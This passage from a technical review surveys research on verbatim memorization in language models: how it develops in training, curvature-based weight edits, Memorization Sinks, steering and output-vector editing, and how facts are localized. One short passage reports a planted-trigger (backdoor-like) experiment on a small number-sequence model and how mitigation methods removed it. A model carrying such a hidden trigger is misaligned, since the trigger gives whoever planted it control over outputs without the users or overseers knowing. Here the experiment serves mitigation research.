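*Apertus* (2025) suggests a similar limit for ordinary prose. It describes models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that were trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training objective. The developers repeated excerpts from books in the training data, then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of an excerpt. The overlap between the models' output and the next 500 tokens stayed at its baseline level however often the excerpt had appeared. The models' general ability apparently couldn't fill the gaps reliably, and one wrong guess can send the rest of the text in another direction.

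Lasy and colleagues propose that a compact "trigger" circuit starts the recitation, while the text itself is spread more widely through the model. This could explain why blocked passages come back, since unlearning might disable the trigger for one prompt while other prompts can still retrieve the text. In their experiments, disrupting 141 connections, or 0.43 percent of the model's total, cut accuracy on memorized tokens from 97 to 12 percent. But the evidence for a self-contained trigger is thin, because the circuit performed poorly when they replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from carefully matched prompts.

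### How memorization develops during training

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed memorized passages through the training of Pythia models. They divided each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different training texts. For one contribution,

change in loss = − sensitivity × size of update × alignment

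Sensitivity is how much the loss on the passage changes when the weights change. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the update moves the weights in a direction that lowers that loss.

Less than 1 percent of the way through training, the one-billion-parameter model already had a lower loss on passages it would eventually memorize than on comparable unmemorized text. This was true after 256 steps for common passages and after 1,000 for rare ones. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted over 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the rate for the comparison text. Its score on a grammar test levelled off at about the same time. Huang and colleagues are right that better models memorize new passages more easily, but a model can start memorizing before it is good at language.

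Eichin and colleagues also suggest why most passages need repetition. Updates from other training texts tended to work against the common memorized passages, especially in the lower layers, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed more copies to relearn them. For passages with five copies or fewer, the alignment with updates from other texts was close to zero, so the model could keep them without much reinforcement. Huang and colleagues would probably reply that some of these rare passages have near-copies that an exact search misses. Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive text, but that wouldn't remove a Bible verse that seems rare only because of its unusual punctuation.

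Their most important result is evidence that recitation does depend on specific weights. They ranked the model's internal weights by how much each contributed to memorization, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Removing about one weight in 50,000 stopped the one-billion-parameter model from reciting any of the sampled passages exactly. The loss on unmemorized text rose by less than 0.1, so perplexity rose by about 10 percent at most. In models of up to that size, intervening on a single attention head was enough.

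A few weights matter far more for recitation than for other text. But a head that affects all the sampled passages more likely supports recitation in general than stores their wording. The researchers also report only whether the model could still recite each passage exactly from its usual prompt, and Huang's stress tests show how misleading that measure can be. Exact recitation is also fragile. Eichin and colleagues couldn't reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the passages on the public list of Pythia's memorized text, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

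### Information that the output doesn't express

A model may also retain information about a text without expressing it. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, studied this for membership, which means whether a text was in the training data, rather than for recitation. At each layer they calculated two scores:

D = how much a linear probe improves on guessing the next token from overall token frequencies

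U = the same improvement when the model's own output weights replace the probe

D estimates how much information the layer contains about the correct next token, and U estimates how much of that information the model's output weights can use. The researchers then compared how further training changed these scores for texts included in that training and for similar texts that were not.

Ordinary fine-tuning on solutions to mathematics problems raised both scores more for the included texts. A form of reinforcement learning designed to make a model reconstruct its training data instead lowered U in general, but less for the included texts. This gave them a relative advantage of as much as 0.20 nats, enough to multiply the probability of the right token by about 1.2. There was no comparable difference in D.

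Training can therefore change how readily a model expresses a text without detectably changing what its internal states contain. This supports the suspicion that a model that stops reciting a passage may not have forgotten it. But Dai and colleagues did not test recitation, and a linear probe can miss information encoded in a more complicated form.

They cite *Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2026) as evidence about the representations that start and maintain memorized behaviour, but that study is another test of whether a text was in the training data. It trained a classifier on measurements of a model's hidden states and attention (2,085 measurements for Pythia 1B). Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the classifier ranked them correctly about 85 percent of the time on average. The middle layers were the most informative.

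The models' confidence varied more from token to token on texts from the training data. Makhija and colleagues suggest that it may peak at "anchor positions" where the model recognizes the text. Such peaks would fit the idea that recitation relies on a few stored cues, but the researchers didn't test whether altering the model's states at those positions would start or stop a recitation.

Their results on reworded text fit less well with the idea that memory consists of abstract states. When they replaced about 15 percent of the words in Wikipedia texts, the classifier for Pythia 1B recognized only 14.6 percent of the altered training texts. The signal seems to depend heavily on exact wording, although an awkward substitute word could lower a model's confidence in any text.

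### Does entangled mean inseparable?

*Guess or Recall?* summarizes Huang's findings by calling verbatim memorization "deeply entangled" with general language ability. It is tempting to conclude that nobody could remove one without damaging the other. That doesn't follow, as a network with two neurons can show. Let g be a signal the model needs for general ability and m a signal it needs for a memorized passage:

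neuron 1 = g + m

neuron 2 = g − m

Later layers recover the general signal by adding the neurons' outputs, which gives 2g, and the memory by subtracting them, which gives 2m. Both signals depend on both neurons, so switching off either neuron damages both signals. But replacing each neuron's output with the average of the two, which is g, erases the memory and leaves the general signal unchanged. This separates the two signals even though neither neuron carries only one of them. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues could separate a rule for addition from stored answers once they knew which frequencies to look at.

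Huang's own experiment provides another counterexample. The two models differ only because one trained on the inserted passages. Subtracting the difference between their weights from that model would produce the control, which never saw the passages and is presumably about as good at everything else. So there is a change to the weights that removes the passages with little effect on other abilities, but it is hard to find without a control model. Removing a passage learned early in training may affect other abilities more, since later learning could depend on it.

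To stop a model from reciting the Dursley sentence, it is enough to break the link between the Dursleys and "thank". The model can still predict "much" after "thank you very".

The strongest evidence that ordinary training mixes memorized text with general features comes from *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025). They trained models on children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times, and compared these with repeated strings of random tokens. Switching off the neurons responsible for the repeated stories harmed the rest of the model more than switching off those responsible for the random strings. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, training a simplified linear network does not converge to a solution that separates memorized text from general features.

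Assigning the repeated stories to their own neurons didn't solve the problem, because the rest of the network adjusted to those neurons and got worse without them. Ghosal and colleagues then adapted a method from Maini and colleagues, who had reserved extra neurons for individual images. They gave each text its own selection of neurons from a common pool and removed the pool after training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, this closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and unseen ones. The models did about as well on new stories as models trained normally.

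Entanglement therefore seems to result from how models are usually trained, and recitation doesn't require it. In a model already trained this way, researchers have to look for directions in the weights that act like "neuron 1 minus neuron 2", for example by using loss curvature.

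## Can a model's weights be split into memorizing and general parts?

Loss curvature is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Training moves the weights until the loss is close to a minimum. From there, moving them a distance d in a direction with curvature h has roughly this effect:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × h × d²

A small change to the weights in a sharp direction makes the model much worse, while it takes a large change in a flat direction to make it noticeably worse.

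Earlier studies found that memorized examples are sharp, meaning that a slight shift in the weights makes the model lose them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. They used this reversal to remove memorized text from a language model without needing a list of the passages to remove.

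### Why memorized text looks flat on average

Suppose researchers measure curvature on a sample of 1,000 passages (the figures are invented). One direction in the weights matters only for a single memorized passage, so its curvature is 500 for that passage and zero for the other 999. Another direction helps with grammar and has a curvature of 5 for every passage.

For the memorized passage alone, the memory direction is 100 times as sharp as the grammar direction. But averaged over the sample, its curvature is only 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5, while the grammar direction's is still 5. A second memorized passage doesn't change these averages much, because it will usually be sharp in a different direction. So the directions that are flattest on average should include those that matter for only a few passages.

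The argument depends on how often a passage occurs. If the sample contained 20 copies of the memorized passage, the passage's direction would have an average curvature of 10 and would look more general than grammar.

### Taking a weight matrix apart

A weight matrix with 4,000 columns and 11,000 rows has 44 million entries. A full description of its curvature would need a number for every pair of entries, or almost 2,000 trillion numbers. Merullo and colleagues therefore approximated it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables. They used the following procedure for each weight matrix W that they edited.

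1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of training text. At each token, record the activations a that enter W and the gradients g at its output, which are the rates at which the loss changes as each output changes.
2. Average these into two tables, A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of each table. These are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the average squared strength of the data along it. Call the eigenvalues of G λᵢ and those of A μⱼ.
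4. Rewrite W as a sum of components. Each component reads one input direction vⱼ, writes one output direction uᵢ, and has a coefficient Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.
5. Give each component the score λᵢ × μⱼ, which approximates its curvature. Keep the highest-scoring components until they make up a chosen share of the total score, set the other coefficients to zero, and add up what remains to get the new matrix.

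In a 2 × 2 case, let G have eigenvalues 4 and 1, and let A have eigenvalues 9 and 1. The coefficients are again invented.

| Component | Score | Coefficient before | Coefficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, v₁ | 4 × 9 = 36 | 2 | 2 |
| u₂, v₁ | 1 × 9 = 9 | 3 | 3 |
| u₁, v₂ | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 | 0 |
| u₂, v₂ | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores add up to 50. Keeping 90 percent of the total means keeping 45, which is exactly the sum of the top two components' scores. Keeping 60 percent would leave only the first component.

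The edit removes the largest coefficient in this example because the score ignores the size of the weights. Setting a coefficient to zero raises the loss by about ½ × score × coefficient². That is a rise of 50 for the component with coefficient 5 and 40.5 for the one with coefficient 3, so the procedure kept the component whose removal would have raised the loss less. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an outside project to reproduce the work on a one-billion-parameter model, proposes multiplying the score by the squared coefficient. It lists expected results from the original paper but no measurements of its own.

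### What the edit removed

Before editing anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized and ordinary text use different components. At layer 22 of OLMo-2 7B, memorized text produced activations 23.1 percent stronger than ordinary text did along the bottom half of the eigenvectors, while ordinary text produced activations 26 percent stronger along the top tenth. The differences are moderate, and both kinds of text use both sets of eigenvectors.

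The difference was larger in an image classifier trained with 10 percent wrong labels. In its last layer, correctly labelled images activated the top tenth of the eigenvectors more than twice as strongly as mislabelled ones. Stronger weight decay generally sharpened the separation.

In OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers, they then edited two of the three weight matrices in each MLP from layers 23 to 25, keeping 60 percent of the total score. They compared the result with BalancedSubnet, a method from Sakarvadia and colleagues' *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. BalancedSubnet needs examples of text to forget and text to keep. It learns an on–off switch for each weight to look for a small set of weights whose removal raises the error on the text to forget but hardly affects the error on the text to keep.

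The second condition preserved accuracy on normal sequences in an experiment by Sakarvadia and colleagues. They trained a four-layer model on number sequences and planted a trigger, after which some sequences repeated one number. The model reproduced 99.5 percent of these planted endings. A version of the method without the second condition cut the reproduction rate to 1.1 percent, but accuracy on normal sequences fell from 97 to 62 percent. BalancedSubnet, which includes the condition, cut the rate to zero and kept accuracy at 96.8 percent.

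Merullo and colleagues tested both methods on memorized web passages and on 512 famous quotations. The model had to produce 48 tokens exactly for the web passages and the last eight tokens exactly for the quotations. The researchers also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into larger and smaller components using only the matrix, without measuring curvature.

| Method | Web passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
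|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The web passages came from the same collection as the ones used to train BalancedSubnet and to choose settings for the curvature edit. The paper's appendix says they were a separate half of that collection, but *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, where the researchers work, says both methods had trained on them. Neither method had used the quotations. BalancedSubnet therefore seems to have learned mainly about the kind of text in its examples, while the curvature edit found something that different kinds of memorized text have in common.

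On average, about 70 percent of the tokens in the edited model's output would have had to change to match the original web passage, so the drop came from more than a few wrong tokens. Shifting the start of the prompt roughly doubled the amount of memorized text the model reproduced after either method, though that amount was low to begin with.

The edit also raised perplexity by 20 percent. SVD did about equally well on this model, which weakens the case that curvature is essential. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a one-billion-parameter model, which still reproduced 28 percent of the quotations after the curvature edit and 40 percent after SVD. It also did better on the image classifier. The curvature edit cut the share of wrong labels that the network reproduced from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and the network then labeled 66.5 percent of the mislabeled images correctly, compared with 58.9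 percent after SVD. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent after the curvature edit. The network had evidently learned enough to recognize many of the mislabeled images, much as Du's model could still calculate sums for which it had memorized wrong answers.

The two edits fail differently in sample outputs. BalancedSubnet often made the model repeat the word "measure", sometimes even after an ordinary prompt such as "The opposite of up is". The model still wrote fluently after the curvature edit. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four,", the edited seven-billion-parameter model wrote "Privet Drive, London, were proud to say that they". The added word "London" is enough to fail an exact-match test, but a reader would still recognize the book.

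### Rarely used, or tied to wording?

The edit also damaged abilities other than recitation. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited model's scores with the original's on a range of benchmarks.

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
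| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On one benchmark of trivia questions, the model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.65 without help, but only from 0.76 to 0.72 with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The model could still read and use a fact from the prompt but had become worse at retrieving one from its weights.

The edited model's errors in mathematics seem to come from calculation rather than planning. In a word problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, it correctly worked out 20, 80 and 160, in the same words as the original model, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260. Its score on Boolean logic puzzles rose from 76 to 81 percent, while its score on multi-step arithmetic fell from 29 to 12 percent.

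BalancedSubnet did less harm here. It kept 98 percent of the original score on the trivia questions and 90 percent on school mathematics problems, while the curvature edit kept 83 and 66 percent. But BalancedSubnet did far worse on another set of simple facts, such as the capitals of countries. The curvature edit removes memorized text that no one listed, but it also removes other things along with it.

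Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about why arithmetic suffers. The model may have memorized many sums as text, or it may calculate them with directions that little else uses. The addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku make the second explanation plausible, since those features are precise and rarely needed but aren't tied to any surface form. A test could compare how much the edit hurts sums that are common in the training data and sums that never appear there. If the model had memorized sums as text, the edit should mainly hurt the common ones.

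Facts give more direct evidence. After the edit, the model's accuracy hardly changed on the largest cities of countries but fell by 78 percent on the chief executives of companies. The researchers ranked these kinds of fact by a rough proxy for frequency, taken from an older model, and accuracy generally fell more on the rarer kinds. Frequency seems to matter for wording too, since the edited model still continued the preamble to the US Constitution word for word.

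| | Common in training text | Rare in training text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Preamble to the Constitution survives | Most of the tested passages are lost |
| Facts | Largest cities mostly survive | Chief executives are mostly lost |

The edit therefore divides the weights mainly by how widely the model uses them. This partly matches the division between meaning and wording, because most memorized passages are useful in only one place and most grammar is useful everywhere. But the edit groups rare facts with rare sentences, because the score λᵢ × μⱼ includes only the strength of activations and their effect on the loss.

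This also settles how the low-curvature components do on the four tests of a claimed separation. They are moderately selective for memorized text, and reciting that text depends on them. But removing them harms other abilities, including answering factual questions worded differently from the training text, which shouldn't depend on components tied to surface form.

A few outputs suggest that the edited model lost a text's wording but kept its meaning. Given part of a parable in the King James Bible, the original model wrote that "the wedding was furnished with guests", while the edited model wrote that "the wedding hall was filled" with guests. However, the new phrase closely matches modern translations, so the model may have switched from one memorized text to another.

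### The same test in smaller networks

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on networks small enough for the researchers to calculate each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary pictures plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could learn only by memorizing them.

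They then projected one layer at a time onto its sharpest directions. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions brought accuracy on real pictures close to its maximum, while the network gave fewer than 30 percent of the noise images the same labels as in training. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions. So only some layers allow this separation. Merullo and colleagues also had to search for suitable layers, using passages they already knew to be memorized.

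The choice of data also mattered. With 10 percent of the labels wrong, the separation was clear when Bernstein and colleagues calculated curvature on correctly labelled images only. It weakened when they included the mislabelled ones, and broke down when they combined all the layers. This is because curvature is averaged over the sample, so memorized examples count for more when they make up more of it. This is probably less of a problem in a language model, where a random sample of training text contains few passages that the model can recite. It could be a problem for a model trained repeatedly on a small collection.

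In another experiment, they trained small transformers on sequences of number pairs, where each sequence followed a hidden rule from a limited set. The models first learned to infer new rules from the examples in the prompt. Later they memorized the rules in the training set and got worse at new ones. Projecting an MLP layer onto its sharpest directions, which removes the flat, low-curvature ones, recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules and reduced performance on the memorized ones. The models had never seen the rules written out, so the flat directions held a set of narrowly useful functions rather than a copy of any text.

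Bernstein and colleagues point out that the method can't delete chosen examples. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) uses K-FAC to do this. It takes a few steps that raise the model's error on selected texts, using the curvature estimate to set how far to move in each direction. This suppresses outputs that are already known, so it doesn't test whether curvature can find memorized text.

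The evidence for the curvature edit on language models comes from Merullo and colleagues' own tests on models with one and seven billion parameters. Work by Bernstein and colleagues supports the underlying idea, but only at a much smaller scale. No comparable tests appear to exist for larger models, and Goodfire lists the behaviour of more capable models among its open questions. Larger models memorize more rare text and know more rare facts, so the balance of benefits and damage may not be the same for them.

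### Building the separation in during training

A developer who controls training can build in the division instead of searching for it afterwards. Ghosal and colleagues do this with Memorization Sinks, a removable pool of neurons. Each training text's identifier determines which neurons in the pool it may use. In their smaller experiments, the pool held 30 percent of the neurons in each MLP, and each text activated about a third of the pool whenever it appeared. All texts shared the other 70 percent.

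Ghosal and colleagues expect the shared neurons not to memorize, although nothing in the design prevents it. Every batch reinforces patterns that apply to many texts, but training reinforces the details of one text only when that text comes up. In between, other texts partly overwrite those details, so they keep fading from the shared neurons. Fewer texts interfere in the pool, so the details accumulate there. Once the pool neurons predict a text well, the shared neurons also have less error left to correct.

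Each pool neuron is off most of the time, so the shared neurons learn to work without it. They failed to do so in the simpler design, which confined repeated texts to neurons of their own. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* had earlier tested Maini's original method, which reserves a few weights for each example, on number sequences. The method prevented nearly all memorization, but accuracy on normal sequences was only about 40 percent, compared with 97 percent after ordinary training.

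In Ghosal's small test, an ordinary model reached a loss close to zero on 100 repeated stories. With the pool switched off, the loss on those stories was about two thirds that of a model that had never memorized them, so most but not all of the advantage from repetition was gone. The larger runs used one billion tokens for a 360-million-parameter model and two billion for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, mostly web text, which is very little data by current standards. In those runs, models trained with sinks did at least as well on new stories as models that had seen each story only once, which suggests they kept what was generally useful about the repetition.

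The main practical difficulty is giving every copy of a text the same identifier. The method tolerated mistakes in 10 percent of cases, but at 50 percent it isolated memorized text much less well. Real collections contain many near-copies, and a model can learn a passage from these alone. If each version had its own identifier, the method would treat the wording they share as general knowledge. Ghosal and colleagues also haven't tested whether determined attempts at extraction could recover the stories.

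Even if the method worked perfectly, it would separate material specific to one document from material shared by many. A fact that appears in only one document would presumably go into the pool along with that document's wording. Ghosal and colleagues suggest giving identifiers to whole topics or sources instead, which would explicitly separate material by topic or source.

### Intervening at the point of recitation

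Two methods from 2026 leave most of the model unchanged and act on the tokens where a recitation can be stopped. Neither tries to find everything the model has memorized.

Pruning a neuron removes all of its effects. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead edit the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The neuron then no longer promotes one particular token, and its effect on other tokens changes as little as possible.

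The adjustment can't be perfect. In OLMo-7B, the vector has about 4,000 entries but influences the scores of about 50,000 tokens, so changing one score changes others. If c is the fraction of the requested change that the edit achieves, then at the strength they used, the neuron's support for the token is multiplied by

1 − 21c

With c = 0.02, the neuron still supports the token at 58 percent of its original strength. With c = 0.2, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron now works against the token. Consistent with this, a version that edited a single position left all 28 passages with c below 0.05 recoverable, compared with 43 percent of those with c of at least 0.2. A more effective version edits the positions in a passage where the change should have the most effect for its size.

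The researchers tested 634 passages that OLMo-7B reproduced, and generated 21 outputs for each after editing. With up to five vector changes per passage, 24 percent of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 2 percent with up to 20 changes. An earlier method, REVS, left 32 percent recoverable after an average of 376 changes. REVS would have looked slightly better than the five-change version if the researchers had generated only a single greedy output per passage, so the ranking depended on how hard they tried to recover the text.

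The damage was also specific to tokens. In other contexts where a suppressed token was correct, the model lost 19 percent of its correct predictions with five changes and 53 percent with 20, compared with 4 percent for REVS. An edit that stops the Dursley sentence at "thank", for instance, might make the model worse at thanking people in general. These losses barely showed up on general benchmarks after a single edit. But after 100 edits in a row, perplexity rose by an average of 53 points from about 17, with increases ranging from 2 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. REVS added only about 2 points. REVS also left fewer passages recoverable on the three other models tested.

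Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, change the activations and leave the weights as they are. They begin by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same texts. For each token, they calculate

signal = log(probability from the model) − log(probability from the reference)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models predict "is", so that token's signal is close to zero. Only the model that has learned the number predicts the digits, so their signal is high. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the top 10 percent of tokens accounted for 30 to 89 percent of the total positive signal. This fits Huang's finding that recitation depends on memory much more at some tokens than at others.

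From the high-signal tokens, they calculate two directions in the activations of one layer. The probe u detects a state that resembles recitation, and the steer v changes the prediction. If h is the activation at a token, the method replaces it with

h − β(u · h)v, but only if the size of u · h exceeds a threshold

β sets the strength. At all other tokens the activation stays as it was. The reference model is needed only for the initial calculation.

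In Pythia 6.9B, this cut recitation from 89 to 7 percent of the tested passages but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. BalancedSubnet slightly lowered perplexity on the same model but left 87 percent of the passages intact. On Pythia 2.8B, it removed nearly all of them but raised perplexity more than steering did. BalancedSubnet probably depends heavily on its settings, since its results vary this much between two models of the same family, so single comparisons with it call for caution.

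Steering worked less well on records the model had seen more often. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on personal records, steering cut full reproduction from 77 to 1 percent for records seen three times, but only from 100 to 84 percent for records seen eight times. In the three-repetition case, steering also lowered the model's score on a separate usefulness test from 0.61 to 0.22. Intervening only after two high readings in a row did less harm but prevented less recitation.

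Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can switch it off gets the recitations back. Hakimi and colleagues do change the weights, but they too say that suppressing an output doesn't show that the information is gone. The signal used for steering also responds to anything the model has learned and the reference model hasn't. Zhang and colleagues note that a single high-signal token may reflect legitimate learning. For example, Alice's phone number would stand out equally whether the model had memorized the sentence containing it or learned the number as a fact about Alice.

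## Where are facts stored, and are they stored as facts?

A model that has learned Alice's phone number as a fact should be able to give it however someone asks, while a model that has only memorized a sentence containing the number may need the preceding words to produce it.

From 2020 to 2023, researchers mostly tried to find where transformers store facts. Their methods resemble those used to find memorized passages, but the prompts are short statements with the last word missing, such as "The capital of Ireland is".

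### Keys and values

MLPs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these layers work as key-value stores, in which a neuron's key matches a pattern in the text and its value makes certain next tokens more likely.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 randomly chosen neurons out of the 65,536 in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most strongly, and they found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the texts often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television shows, without sharing any obvious wording.

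The values fit the account less well. The researchers compared the token each value promoted most with the token that followed its key's strongest example. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and matched at most 3.5 percent of the time in the upper ones. That is far above chance (0.0004 percent), but far below what a table of stored answers would produce. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction was one that none of its neurons would have made alone. So if MLPs store facts, retrieving one usually involves many neurons.

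The key-value description is still common. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, but note that many newer models add a third table of weights to each MLP, which acts as a gate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has also revived interest in studying the original keys and values themselves.

### Neurons for the capital of Ireland

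Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts. They used BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in blanks, and gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Their attribution method was integrated gradients, which Chang and colleagues later tested on planted sentences. Let w be a neuron's normal activation, and P(a) the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set that activation to a. The neuron's score is

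score = w × average slope of P(a) as a rises from 0 to w

For a single neuron, this equals P(w) − P(0), the drop in the model's predicted probability when the neuron is off. The researchers approximated it in 20 steps.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the phrasing of the prompt. To filter these out, the researchers repeated the procedure with about nine wordings and kept only the neurons that scored highly on most of them, so the method already includes the rewording test. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, but the number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the filter until the average fell between two and five.

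Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. Switching off the same number of neurons chosen for strong activation reduced the probability by only 1.5 percent. The knowledge neurons matter, but if "Dublin" started with a probability of 50 percent, it would still have about 35 percent without them, so most of the support for the answer must come from elsewhere.

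The neurons responded to more than the names. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 on a sentence that praised Dublin as a destination. However, two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, so some neurons probably represent the idea of a capital rather than the fact about Ireland.

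*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extended the idea of knowledge neurons to models that handle both images and text. But integrated gradients did worse than pruning in Chang's test, and critics have questioned whether these neurons store facts at all.

### Tracing "Seattle"

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They ran the model on the sentence in three ways:

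1. In the clean run, they gave the model the sentence and saved all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model could no longer tell which landmark the sentence was about, so "Seattle" became less likely.
3. In the restored run, they added the same noise but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. The rest of the network then ran as usual.

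The effect of the restored state is

effect = P("Seattle" with noise and the restored state) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name raised that probability by 8.7 points, almost half of what the noise had removed, though an appendix implies a rise of only 6.5 points. States just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected, but the effect so early in the sentence was a new finding.

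A restored state might only identify the landmark, leaving later layers to look up the city. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the MLPs at that token frozen in their noisy condition. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers still did. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn the name into information about the landmark. Restoring a single MLP's output had little effect. The effect was clear only when they restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers together, which raised the probability by 6.6 points. Doing the same with attention outputs at that token raised it by 1.6 points.

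Individual facts don't always follow the average pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to be "Madame", which looks more like a guess based on a French title than recall.

The pattern held in other GPT-style models with up to 20 billion parameters. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important in GPT-style models, but found that models based on Qwen rely more on attention. So the common claim that transformers store facts in their middle MLPs is too general.

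### From a name to an answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found three steps in how GPT-2 and GPT-J get from a subject's name to the one property needed to complete a prompt. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

First, the early MLPs add information about the subject to the state at the last token of its name. The researchers applied the model's output weights to this state and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. By the upper layers, nearly half were words that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early MLPs in a row cut the share of such words by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent.

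Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") moves to the end of the prompt. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use this information to pick out the right property of the subject. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31 percent for MLPs.

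The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before a head promoted it to first place, so the heads do more than pass on the most prominent word. In 30 percent of these cases in GPT-2, the head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. Attention weights therefore seem to hold part of some facts too, and a fact may be stored in more than one place.

The enriched state also mixes words that are true of the subject with words that are only related to it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, it favoured "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure of enrichment counts both kinds of word. The researchers included only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their results show how a model retrieves facts it already knows, but not how it learned them.

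### From recited text to usable fact

In an earlier part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li studied how models acquire facts. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then gives her home town, university (MIT), subject, employer (Meta) and the city where she worked. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked them the same kinds of questions about the other half.

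Models trained on one biography of each person could reproduce the text almost perfectly, but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after training on the biographies 1,350 times. Varying the text greatly improved accuracy.

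| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer to predict each detail before it appeared in the biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could hardly predict Anya's employer until the token just before "Meta", when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. In the model trained on five varied biographies, the probe was already nearly 100 percent accurate after her name.

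The first model had apparently learned that someone with this birth date, home town and university works at Meta. It had no direct link from "Anya Briar Forger" to "Meta", so it couldn't answer a question that gave only her name. The second model had that link. Training on five wordings that kept the details in the same order produced the link only partly, presumably because the model could still rely on that order.

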